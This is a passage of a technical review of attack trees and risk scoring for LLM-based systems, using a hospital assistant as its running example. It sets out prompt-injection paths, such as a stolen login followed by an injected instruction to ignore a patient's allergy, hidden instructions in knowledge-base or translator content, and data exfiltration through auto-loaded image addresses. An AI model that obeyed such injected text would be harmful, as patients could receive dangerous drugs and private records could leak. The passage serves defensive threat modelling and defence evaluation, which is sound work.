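Each attack path has three parts. A precondition is something that must already be true, or have gone wrong, before the attack can work. Execution is the attack itself. The final impact is the harm, which belongs at the root of the tree. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* joins the preconditions to the execution with a SAND (sequential AND), because an attacker can't exploit access they don't yet have.

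A threat table may list prompt injection through the knowledge base in a single row. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* splits that threat into three parts. The precondition is that the assistant uses text from outside sources without cleaning it. In the execution phase, the attacker hides an instruction in one of those sources. The impact is that the assistant recommends a drug the patient should not take. A hospital can see from this breakdown, but not from the original row, that it could clean the text, protect the source or limit the harm.

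The distinction between precondition and execution is not always clear. In the example, planting the hidden instruction was the execution step, but elsewhere the same paper gives the instruction's presence as the precondition. Either choice can work, but two analysts could easily draw different trees for the same attack.

### Intervening in medical procedures

The tree for this goal has five main branches, any of which is supposed to be enough.

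| Branch | Preconditions | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Control of the prompt channel | Direct or indirect injection |
| Session mismanagement | Weak authentication, poor separation between users, or old conversations left in memory | Hijacking a session, or planting a session identifier |
| Orchestration errors | No integrity checks, weak authentication between components, or unchecked shared memory | Adding or misrouting tasks, poisoning memory, or impersonating a tool |
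| Model tampering | Access to the model's files, and no check that they are genuine | Poisoning, replacement or extraction |
| Interception of web sessions | None given | Altering traffic between the user and the web application |

The prompt-injection branch is the most detailed. Written as an outline, it requires both of these steps, in this order:

1. Gain control of the prompt channel in any one of five ways:
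   - steal a user's login or session token
   - infect a user's device and alter prompts before they leave it
   - misuse a legitimate account
   - steal an API key and send prompts straight to the server
   - intercept prompts on the network and change them
2. Inject instructions in either of two ways:
   - directly, by writing them openly, putting them in request parameters, disguising them, or using an algorithm to find wording that works
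   - indirectly, by hiding them in harmless-looking content that reaches the model through the translator, the knowledge base, or a person or tool that passes it on, or by using a compromised plugin

In one path through this outline, an attacker tricks a doctor into revealing a password, logs in and adds an instruction to disregard a patient's allergy. If the doctor later continues the conversation and asks about treatment, the assistant may suggest a drug the patient is allergic to. The tree shows that the conventional attack, stealing the password, has to come before the prompt injection.

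*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* divides the harm at the root of its tree into four risks: misdiagnosis, unauthorised procedures, wrong medication, and information about one patient affecting another's care. An injected prompt may be enough to change a drug recommendation, but to have an unapproved scan carried out, the attacker usually also needs an orchestrator that acts on the model's output without a further check. Modelling the second attack requires an AND between two main branches that the tree presents as alternatives.

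### Leaking records and disrupting access

One path to the patient records goes through the assistant's memory. If the hospital does not check session tokens properly, an attacker can use a stolen token to take over a doctor's session, then retrieve the patient information that the assistant kept from earlier in the conversation.

An attacker who wants to intervene in treatment could use the same hijacked session to add false information instead of reading what was there. Checking tokens properly would therefore obstruct paths to both goals. This can be hard to see in a long threat table, which may list the two kinds of harm in different rows without showing that they start with the same weakness.

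One path to disrupting access starts with an assistant that doesn't limit how many requests it accepts. An attacker submits tasks that keep the agents and tools calling one another in a loop. The system slows down or stops, and a doctor in the emergency department can't get a record in time.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's third tree has seven branches, which share five preconditions: no limit on queries, poor session management, poor authentication, no input validation, and interfaces that accept unlimited traffic. Any one of these is enough. This suits the looping attack but seems wrong for some of the others. An attacker could flood the translation company's own servers without exploiting any weakness in the hospital. Installing a model with a hidden delay requires access to the model, which isn't among the five preconditions.

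The same name can also refer to different weaknesses. "Weak authentication" appears under both session mismanagement, where it concerns the tokens that identify users, and orchestration errors, where it concerns interfaces between the system's own components. A stronger login for doctors would help with the first but do little for the second. An analyst should check that two entries describe the same weakness in the same place before counting them as a shared precondition.

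A precondition that several paths really do share can be drawn once or copied onto each path. If it is drawn once, the diagram is no longer strictly a tree, and Kordy and colleagues note that calculations on it can become much slower. Copies keep the calculations simple, but someone has to remember to update them all.

### Who decides which branches exist

The analysts decide which attacks go into the tree. Schneier advises them to list every attack they can think of, show the tree to somebody else, add that person's ideas and repeat, perhaps for months. Even then, he writes, "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack." Nagaraja and Bahsi had the advantage of starting from a threat list that drew on ATLAS and OWASP, but a threat missing from that list would probably be missing from their trees.

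In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) give the system's owner more influence over what goes at the root. They start with the assets that need protecting and ask the owner how serious it would be to lose, leak or corrupt each one. They applied this method to a small booking business whose developer uses OpenClaw, the agent that Check Point's researchers attacked through its memory. They analysed seven assets and identified nine harmful outcomes, each of which could be the root of a tree.

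Some of their trees contain no attacker. In one example, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so it also cancels bookings that customers have paid for. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention bugs that send tasks to the wrong place, but trees built around attackers' goals would normally leave out a mistake like this one. That is reasonable in a study of attacks, though a hospital would still want to know about such mistakes because they could also harm patients.

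The hospital tree for leaked records has no separate step for getting the data out after an injection, whereas the MATRA tree for stolen customer records requires the attacker both to manipulate the model and to get the data out. The step is unnecessary when an attacker has taken over a doctor's session, because the answer appears on the attacker's screen, but an attacker who planted text in the knowledge base still has to get the data out. EchoLeak's discoverers did this by having the browser load an image. The hospital tree therefore omits the part of the attack that conventional network defences are most likely to detect.

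Van hamme and colleagues accept that their trees are limited by what the analysts know and what the threat catalogues contain. They argue that a tree at least shows where a new technique belongs and which outcomes it affects. This is an advantage over an unstructured list, but only once somebody has heard of the technique.

Analysts can also check a tree formally. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, point out that trees made by hand may omit attacks or contain branches that don't apply to the system. They attribute this partly to short, vague labels. In their method, each node specifies the situation before and after the step, and the analyst compares the tree with a model of everything the system can do.

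Even an informal version of this check is enough to show problems in the hospital trees. In one tree, extraction is classed as model tampering, and therefore as a way to intervene in medical procedures, although copying the model does not change a patient's treatment.

The logic of the poisoning branch also differs between the two papers. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* requires all three preconditions, including planned retraining, while *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* joins the same three with "or". The "and" version makes more sense, because with "or" a hospital that never retrained its model would still seem vulnerable to poisoned training data.

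A full formal check would also require someone to build a model of the whole hospital system. If that model left out the connection to the translator, the check would not find attacks that used that connection.

### Open-ended text and agents that make their own plans

To keep an attack tree finite, the analyst can group prompts by where they enter and what they achieve, because an attacker can word an injection in countless ways. A single leaf, such as "hidden instructions in a translator's reply", then covers every wording in every language. The tree doesn't show whether a particular prompt would work, so the analyst has to test that separately.

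Nagaraja and Bahsi partly follow this approach. They group indirect injections by route but most direct ones by wording, such as disguised text or text found by an algorithm. The groups based on route should last as long as the design does, but those based on wording could easily become outdated.

An agent that plans its own steps is harder to cover with an attack tree. The MATRA trees list the ways data can leave the system instead of the plans an agent might make, because stolen data has to leave by some route whatever the plan. OpenClaw, for example, can send data with a command, in an email, or in the address of an image that the user's chat app loads automatically. This approach works well when the agent has few tools. When an agent can run any command, a leaf labelled "runs a command" covers so many possible actions that it is not very informative.

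Trees also can't show repetition, since their branches never lead back to an earlier step. An analyst could draw a tree of how the Morris II worm infects one email assistant, but the tree would not show that assistant sending the worm's prompt to the next one. Van hamme and colleagues tested their method on a single agent and say it may need extending to follow an attack from one agent to another.

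### Whether the attacker must compromise the prompt channel

Nagaraja and Bahsi call the first step of the prompt-injection branch "Compromise of Prompt Channel" and count being a malicious user as one way to achieve it. But a patient who logs in with their own account and types a harmful request hasn't compromised anything, because the channel is working as the hospital intended. The same is true of the malicious customer in the MATRA study, since the business invites customers to send support emails and the agent is supposed to read them.

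A better label would be "the attacker can put text in the prompt", which is true of all five footholds. The change matters because the hospital can make passwords harder to steal, but it can't keep patients out of a service meant for them. A malicious patient meets the precondition from the start, so the hospital can only stop the attack at a later step.

The new label would also draw attention to whose care the attacker can affect. A patient who manipulates the assistant in their own session may get bad advice only for themselves. To harm someone else, they would also need, for example, memory shared between users or permission to change other patients' records. The prompt-injection branch does not include this precondition.

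The tree's more serious mistake is that it requires control of the prompt channel for indirect as well as direct injection. All five footholds involve prompts on their way from a user, and an attacker who edits a knowledge base article needs none of them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines indirect injection as an attack in which the attacker does not control the user's input and relies on the agent to fetch the planted content. That definition rules out all five footholds. EchoLeak began with an email from a stranger and agentjacking began with a false error report, so this branch has no path for either attack.

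If the prompt channel includes everything that ends up in the prompt, the tree should include the translator, the knowledge base and the plugins among the footholds. But they appear only in the execution step, after the attacker has supposedly gained control by other means.

The simplest fix is to give indirect injection its own branch with two preconditions: the attacker can influence a source, and the application puts text from that source in the context window. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* comes close to this in its knowledge base example, which doesn't mention the prompt channel. With the current tree, a hospital that secured its logins, devices, keys and network might conclude that it had made prompt injection much harder, even though anyone who could edit a source article could still inject instructions. Any scores or defences based on the tree would repeat this error.

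### What the authors validated

Nagaraja and Bahsi tested their method by applying it to their own design for a hospital system. This shows that the method can combine conventional, model and conversational attacks in one tree. They had no running system to attack, so the test does not show that the paths would work.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* describes a planned review of its method and results by healthcare professionals and security practitioners, and calls this step critical. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* adds vulnerability scores and defences but reports no such review. A doctor might have noticed that a pharmacist would always catch a certain wrong recommendation, and a security tester might have questioned the precondition for indirect injection.

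They also suggest that language models could draft trees and propose missing preconditions for people to check. That could speed up the work, but a draft based on these trees might well repeat their mistakes. Giving the same threat list to several teams and comparing their trees would be more informative. If the teams disagreed about which steps need an AND, the hospital would know which parts of the tree to examine before relying on it.

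## Scoring the likelihood and severity of a multi-step path

An attack tree may show a hospital a dozen ways someone could interfere with treatment, but the hospital still has to decide which to deal with first. Nagaraja and Bahsi ranked the paths in their trees twice, first with their own ratings on a five-point scale and then with a formula that security teams already use to score software flaws.

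### Likelihood times impact

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. A likelihood of 1 means the attack requires insider access or rare conditions, 3 means it is feasible with moderate effort, and 5 means it is trivial or already happening. An impact of 1 means no clinical harm, 3 means recoverable harm to one patient, and 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system.

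The likelihood of each attack path depends on how much clinical knowledge the attacker needs and how technically difficult the attack is.

| Attack path | Clinical or procedural knowledge | Technical difficulty | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Low | Low | 4 |
| Session mismanagement | Medium | Medium | 3–4 |
| Interception of web sessions | Low | Medium | 3 |
| Orchestration errors | High | Medium to high | 2–3 |
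| Model tampering | Medium | High | 2–3 |

The ranges mostly reflect the difference between outsiders and insiders. For example, session mismanagement scores 3 if the attacker uses a stolen token blindly, and 4 if the attacker is a developer who knows how long tokens last.

When several paths lead to the same harm, Nagaraja and Bahsi take the likelihood from the most plausible path instead of averaging, because adding harder paths doesn't make an easy one more difficult. They publish scores only for the four risks under the goal of intervening in medical procedures.

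| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Misdiagnosis scores highest because a prompt injection can cause it without medical knowledge or special access, and a missed stroke or sepsis can kill. Corrupted medication advice is equally likely, since telling the model to ignore an allergy is no harder, but Nagaraja and Bahsi give it a lower impact score because they mainly expect hospitalisation or a slower recovery.

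Unauthorised procedures get a likelihood of 3 because the orchestrator also has to act on the injected instruction without a further check. The impact is 4 because a patient could undergo needless surgery or radiation exposure. Mixing up two patients' information requires poor separation between sessions or help from an insider, and staff can often reverse the effects.

Some of these ratings are debatable. One of the paper's examples of corrupted advice is an unsafe dose of a cardiac drug, which could be fatal. If the impact of corrupted advice were rated 5, it would score 20, the same as misdiagnosis. The paper calls prompt injection "always feasible" and mentions its visibility in real deployments, which seems to fit a likelihood of 5 better than 4. Changing either rating by one point changes these scores by three to five points.

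Multiplication can also give very different risks the same score. A rare attack that kills somebody (1 × 5) scores the same as an almost certain one that only disrupts the user interface (5 × 1).

### Exploitability from CVSS

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi replace the likelihood ratings with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS is the standard way to score the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. They use version 3.1, which calculates exploitability, or how easy an attack is, by multiplying four factors:

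E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Anywhere on the network 0.85; an adjacent network 0.62; local access 0.55; physical access 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on special conditions, such as precise timing | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; an ordinary account 0.62; an administrator's account 0.27 |
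| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody other than the attacker has to do something | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

The easiest possible attack scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. If its complexity were high, it would score 2.22.

A hospital that is still designing its assistant has no known flaws to score. For each leaf of the tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore find a similar flaw in the public CVE catalogue and borrow its ratings. If several flaws fit, they use the most exploitable one. They then combine the scores as follows:

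- At an OR, the result is the highest score, because the attacker can choose the easiest option.
- At an AND, the result is the lowest score, because the hardest step limits the attacker.
- At a SAND, which joins the preconditions to the attack itself, the result is again the lowest score. Before comparing the two, the analyst replaces the attack's complexity rating with the one that most of the preconditions have. A tie counts as high.

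The replacement reflects the idea that a stable foothold makes the next step easier. Nagaraja and Bahsi carry over only complexity because the other three factors describe the attack step itself, and carrying them over would count them twice.

The analyst scores impact only once, at the root of the tree, by rating the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56). The impact is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)). The base score is the sum of the impact and the path's exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Because the lower nodes exclude impact, a hijacked session has the same exploitability whether the attacker goes on to alter treatment or steal records.

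### The prompt-injection branch

The prompt-injection branch begins with five footholds, any of which is enough.

| Foothold | Complexity | Privileges required | User interaction | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen user login | Low | Ordinary account | No | 2.84 |
| Infected user device | Low | None | No | 3.89 |
| Malicious user | Low | Ordinary account | No | 2.84 |
| Stolen API key | Low | Ordinary account | Yes | 2.07 |
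| Intercepted web session | High | None | No | 2.22 |

All five footholds are possible over the network, and the highest score among them is 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection step is rated low complexity too. Direct and indirect injection both score 3.89. The exploitability of the whole path is the lower of the two stages' scores, which is also 3.89.

Nagaraja and Bahsi assume a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score and rounding up gives a base score of 7.5, which is "High" on the CVSS scale.

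### Why most paths score 7.5

Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 main branches have the same base score.

| Attacker's goal | Branches that score 7.5 | Other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening in medical procedures | Prompt injection, session mismanagement, orchestration errors, model tampering | Interception of web sessions, 5.9 |
| Leaking patient records | Compromise of the user's session, compromise of the model's session, extraction of training data | None |
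| Disrupting access | Orchestrator abuse, resource exhaustion, attacks on external tools, prompt injection, model tampering, access control abuse | Prompt flooding, 6.5 |

No path could have scored above 7.5 by this method. Each goal damages only one of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which fixes the impact at 3.60, and exploitability cannot exceed 3.89. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a published severity of 9.3. Published scores can exceed 7.5 because they may count several kinds of damage, or damage beyond the component with the flaw.

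The ceiling also makes mistakes in the trees hard to detect from the score. For example, the prompt-injection branch wrongly requires one of the five footholds even for indirect injection, but removing that requirement would not change the score.

Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that the scores are bunched and attribute this to their choice of severe, network-based attacks on a system without defences. They warn that two paths scoring 7.5 are not necessarily equivalent, and consider the change in a score after adding defences more informative. This advice is sensible, but it means the initial scores barely help a hospital decide where to start.

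The two papers also rank the steps differently. The first rates intercepting a web session at 3 for likelihood and model tampering at 2 or 3, because tampering requires access to the weights or the training pipeline. The second gives model tampering the maximum exploitability score of 3.89 and interception 2.22. The first ranking seems more believable, because the second depends on which published flaws were chosen to represent each step.

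Even the 6.5 for prompt flooding is uncertain, because the flaw that Nagaraja and Bahsi used had no official version 3.1 score and they worked out its ratings themselves.

### Problems with the combining rules

Under the rule for AND and SAND, a path with one hard step at 2.22 scores 2.22, and so does a path with five such steps. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 3%.

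CVSS scores are not probabilities, so an analyst can't multiply them to score a path. Taking the lowest score avoids this mistake, but then the number of steps has no effect on the result, which is awkward for a method meant to score multi-step attacks.

The OR rule has the opposite problem. It rates five ways to gain a foothold as no more dangerous than the easiest one alone. This would be reasonable if the attacker knew in advance which route was open, but an attacker who has to find out by trying benefits from having more routes. If each of five routes had an independent 20% chance of being open, the chance that at least one was open would be 67%.

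The majority rule is harder to defend because giving the attacker an extra option can lower the score. Suppose the attacker has one foothold, which has low complexity, and both it and the injection have an exploitability of 3.89. The path then also scores 3.89. If the attacker discovers a second foothold with high complexity, the two complexity ratings tie, and a tie counts as high. The exploitability of the injection, and therefore of the path, falls to 2.22, and the base score drops from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the low-complexity foothold is still available.

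Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule "conservative", but it assumes that the attack is harder, whereas a conservative security assessment normally assumes the worst. Scoring ties as low complexity would fix this example, but a third foothold with high complexity would bring the problem back.

A better method would score each combination of a foothold and an attack step separately and take the highest result, so that adding an option could never lower the path's score. In the example, the easy foothold would give 3.89 and the difficult one 2.22, so the path would stay at 3.89.

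The same rule ignores the difficulty of the attack step. Stealing a password may be easy, but writing an injection that gets past a filter may take weeks. Because most footholds have low complexity, the rule usually gives the injection low complexity too, regardless of the published flaw's rating.

### Scores borrowed from other software

The prompt injection score of 7.5 depends on the infected-device foothold, which scores 3.89. Without it, the highest foothold score would be 2.84 and the base score would fall to 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the 3.89 from CVE-2025-22457, CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-32433, which are flaws in Ivanti's VPN gateways, Microsoft's SharePoint servers and the SSH server in Erlang, a programming platform. These flaws let attackers take over servers remotely, but infecting a patient's phone would probably require different conditions, such as persuading the patient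 to install something.

A CVSS score also assumes that the flaw exists, so an exploitability score of 3.89 means only that an attack is easy on a machine that has the flaw. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to approximate likelihood, which leaves out how likely a particular machine is to have the flaw.

Language-based attacks are also hard to score consistently, because analysts can reasonably rate the same technique differently. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) rates the indirect injection technique of Greshake and colleagues as high in complexity and requiring user interaction, which gives an exploitability score of 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi rated indirect injection as low in complexity and requiring no user interaction, which gives 3.89.

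The user-interaction factor is especially unclear. A doctor who asks the assistant an ordinary question may cause it to retrieve a poisoned article, but the doctor hasn't opened an attachment or approved anything. CVSS 3.1 records only whether user interaction is required. Version 4.0, released in 2023, also separates passive from active interaction, which suits this case better.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also note that version 3.1 cannot directly represent attacks that run up the cost of using the model or trap agents in a loop. They say that approximating such attacks with the four factors makes different attacks look alike, and they suggest rescoring the trees with version 4.0.

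### The effect of repeated attempts

CVSS gives an attack one complexity rating, but an injected prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table uses invented success rates to show how quickly this probability grows with *k*.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
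|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

In the hospital, a single poisoned article has another chance to work each time someone's question retrieves it, so even an injection that fails 99 times out of 100 could be a serious threat.

Repeated attempts also make persistence more valuable. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 20% chance of success. If the attacker has to start again after any failure, ten attempts at the whole attack give a 34% chance of success. If the first step lasts once it works, as a stolen login might, the attacker can try each step up to ten times. The chance of completing both then rises to about 80%, but the SAND rule would give the two attacks the same score.

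Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter that blocks an email today will probably block an identical one tomorrow. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure may do better than the formula predicts, while a hospital that locks an account after a few suspicious prompts would limit the number of attempts. A useful test report would therefore include the success rate, the number of attempts allowed, and whether the attacker can change the wording between them.

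### How well CVSS separates attacks on models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan studied 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, extraction and poisoning. They rated each attack with CVSS and three other systems:

- DREAD averages scores out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- The OWASP Risk Rating combines factors such as the attacker's skill and motivation with technical and business harm.
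- SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) leads to a decision, such as "immediate" or "scheduled", instead of a number.

The researchers used three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, to propose scores, then averaged the scores and checked the reasoning behind them. They had first tested the models on flaws that already had official scores, and most of the CVSS ratings matched. The models' training data could have included those official scores, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

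Most of the CVSS factors hardly varied. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most required no privileges or user interaction. Impact differed between types of attack but not much within each type. Attack complexity was the most useful factor for telling attacks apart. DREAD did little better, since its damage scores were mostly 7, 8 or 9 and only reproducibility varied much, though not for every type of attack.

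Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for these attacks. Their evidence is stronger for the individual factors than for the total scores. Their eight prompt injections have CVSS scores from 5.9 (medium) to 9.3 (critical), a wide enough range to affect the order in which a team fixes them. They also made some arithmetic errors that narrow the range of their jailbreak scores. One attack listed at 5.4 scores only 3.7 under the standard formula.

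A factor with the same value for every attack doesn't help to rank them, but the value may still be correct. For example, most attacks on an online model do arrive over the network.

The larger problem is that the four scoring systems rate the same attack differently. One of the 56 attacks was a poisoning attack on clinical language models.

| System | Rating of the clinical poisoning attack |
|---|---|
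| CVSS | 5.9, medium |
| DREAD | 7.2, high |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Critical |
| SSVC | Immediate action |

*LLM in the Middle* found a similar disagreement, rating six threats as critical with the OWASP Risk Rating and none with CVSS 3.1. Many of its threats have tied scores. It also considers how a threat changes with the application's design, including where the prompts come from, what resources the model can reach and whether customers share infrastructure.

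Nagaraja and Bahsi respond to Mansour Bahar and Wazan by arguing that CVSS fails to distinguish attacks only when analysts score them in isolation, and that combining the attacks into paths should restore the differences. Their results don't support this, because 13 of 15 branches have the same score. The paths do differ in structure, which shows engineers where an attack depends on weak session handling or an unprotected orchestrator, but engineers would get that information from the trees without any scores.

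*SkillVetBench* (2026) compared CVSS 4.0 scores with the verdicts of a language model judge on "skills", packages that give an agent new abilities. In two categories, data exposure and supply chain, the average CVSS scores were only 1.84 and 2.30, but the judge flagged these skills as suspicious. *SkillVetBench* attributes the difference to instructions that send data out and to software that the skill loads only when it runs, neither of which static scoring can model. This is a plausible weakness of CVSS, but the disagreement does not prove that the judge was right.

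Nagaraja and Bahsi chose CVSS over DREAD because CVSS has standard definitions and a large public database of scored flaws. DREAD has one advantage for language-based attacks because its reproducibility score measures how reliably an attack works. Tete, who used DREAD for the medical assistant LLM-Doctor, could record that an injection worked only some of the time. But DREAD averages its scores, which weakens this advantage because a low score for discoverability can offset a high one for damage.

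### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do.

An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, persistent memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The assessor divides the sum by 10 and multiplies the result by the difference between 10 and the CVSS score. This gives the amount to add to the CVSS score, which a multiplier reduces if nobody has demonstrated an exploit. Finally, the assessor can multiply the total by as little as 0.67 if the agent has strong, tested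 defences.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack's CVSS score is 2.1. The ten factors add up to 6.5, and the multiplier for a demonstrated exploit is 0.97, so the amount added to the CVSS score is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. The final score of 7.1 moves the attack from low to high severity.

The example's CVSS score wrongly counts the attacker's conversation with the assistant as active user interaction. CVSS counts interaction only by people other than the attacker. One of the language models in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study made the same error until the researchers corrected it. With the right rating, the attack's initial score would be higher and would need a smaller increase.

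Unlike the hospital calculation, AIVSS reflects that an injection is more dangerous in an agent with wide permissions and a long memory. But it also narrows the range of scores. In OWASP's ten examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, while the final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. A team with ten such findings would have little basis for postponing any of them.

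OWASP says that unpredictable agents require a shift from "exploitability" to "probability". However, the formula doesn't include a measured success rate or a number of attempts. Unpredictability is one of the ten factors and can only raise the score, even though it may also make an attacker's first attempt more likely to fail.

OWASP tells assessors not to average the scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. The scores rank severity, but equal gaps between them don't represent equal differences in harm. The same applies to the hospital's likelihood and impact ratings, where a score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10.

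A hospital couldn't use the score of 7.5 from its attack tree in the AIVSS formula, which accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores. AIVSS also scores one vulnerability at a time. CVSS 4.0 lets the assessor record harm to downstream systems, but neither CVSS nor AIVSS has a rule for a stolen login that makes an injection possible, so the hospital would still need the tree to connect the two steps.

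## Choosing controls and where to place them on the path

Even when most attack paths have the same score, a hospital can use the paths to decide where to place its defences. It can try to keep an attacker's text out of the context window, or assume that some will get in and limit what that text can do.

Both NVIDIA and Brodt and colleagues advise assuming that some prompt injections will get through. One practical reason is that developers know how to restrict the ordinary software that acts on a model's output. A filter has to recognise an attack in any wording, whereas code that restricts outgoing email only has to check the recipient.

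This argument is weaker for medical advice. If a doctor follows a false dosage from an assistant, no other software has to act, so limits on tools and network connections won't help. The hospital still has to protect the sources the assistant reads and have someone check the doses.

### How well filters and trained models resist

Developers can use a filter to detect or remove injected instructions, and model makers can train their models to ignore them. These defences often work well against a fixed set of attack texts, but much less well against an adaptive attacker, who sees how a defence responds and keeps rewriting the text.

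Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve defences in 2025 and raised the success rate from nearly zero to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap on a small open model, where the best fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8%, averaged over several defences.

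Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven recent models in 100 scenarios. In each, an agent uses tools for a user, and the attacker can add text to what one tool returns. The attack succeeds if the agent makes a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the attacker has to get an agent that is booking a tutoring session to record a set of invented vital signs. The attacker's goals were not openly malicious, so a model couldn't resist simply by recognising a dangerous request. Sixteen AI agents, working in teams and sharing notes, searched for wording that would make the attacks succeed, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

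The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, failed in 34 scenarios, 13 of them within the first 150 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 90, and three open-weight models failed in 99 each. The attacker's ability also mattered, since weaker Gemini models attacking Argon almost never succeeded within 150 attempts.

The researchers had switched off the separate filters around the Gemini models, so these figures apply to the models alone. Their attackers could also see how close each attempt came to succeeding, which few real attackers can. But a real attacker can often practise on their own account before targeting anyone else.

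Some filters resist attacks better than the 2025 results suggest. *MINE* (2026) describes one that removes irrelevant passages from a document before the model answers. When the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked, 4.76% of attacks succeeded on one test set and 23.20% on another. In the paper's speed tests, filtering and answering together took less than a second per question.

Filters are therefore worth having, but a hospital shouldn't rely on them. They can stop text copied from an old attack, and they force a determined attacker to make more attempts, which the hospital may notice.

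### The lethal trifecta as a design test

Willison's "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and external communication is also a quick design test. If an application has all three, the team should try to remove one, at least for the current task.

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital assistant, in Spanish, whether a new drug is safe for a patient. The assistant needs an article from the knowledge base, the patient's record and the outside translator, so it has all three properties. The hospital could remove the outside connection by running a translator on its own machines, but it would also have to stop the doctor's browser from loading images from other sites, the route that EchoLeak used. Any request whose content the model can influence counts as outside communication, even a web search.

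The hospital could instead keep the article and the record apart. NVIDIA suggests processing trusted and untrusted material in separate calls to the model. One call could read the article without seeing the record, and another could read the record and answer the doctor. But if the first call passes on a free-text summary, that summary can carry injected instructions into the second call. The separation is much stronger if the first call can return only something narrow, such as a drug name from a fixed list.

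The test covers only data theft. An assistant with no outside connection can still give a false dosage, and one that can edit records can corrupt them. For those harms, the hospital should ask whether untrusted text can influence a decision or an action that would be hard to reverse.

### What the main controls cost

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 21 kinds of defence and rated the cost of each, using their own judgement rather than measurements. The table gives their ratings for the controls most relevant here.

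| Control | Main stage affected | Loss of usefulness | Effort to build | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Initial access | Low | Low | High |
| Plan-then-execute | Initial access | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Instruction–data separation | Initial access | High | High | Medium |
| Filtering of stored and retrieved text | Persistence | Low | Medium | High |
| Regular memory resets | Persistence | High | High | Low |
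| Least privilege for tools | Lateral movement | Medium | High | Medium |
| Sandboxing | Action on objective | High | High | Low |
| User confirmation | Persistence, action on objective | Medium | Medium | Low |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that every defence that prevents an attack, rather than just making it less likely, makes the application noticeably less useful. They found no defences aimed at reconnaissance, although NVIDIA recommends some simple ones, such as removing technical details from error messages.

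### Planning before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, the application plans all its steps before it reads any outside text. If a doctor asks it to email a colleague a summary of some test results, the plan is to fetch the results, summarise them and send the email. An instruction hidden in the results can't add a payment or a second email to this plan. It can still change the summary, and also the recipient if the application takes the address from the same document. It may also take effect later, when the application makes its next plan, as the delayed attacks on such designs showed.

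A fixed plan makes the application less flexible. If the results show that the doctor also needs an older scan, the application can't fetch it unless the plan allowed for that.

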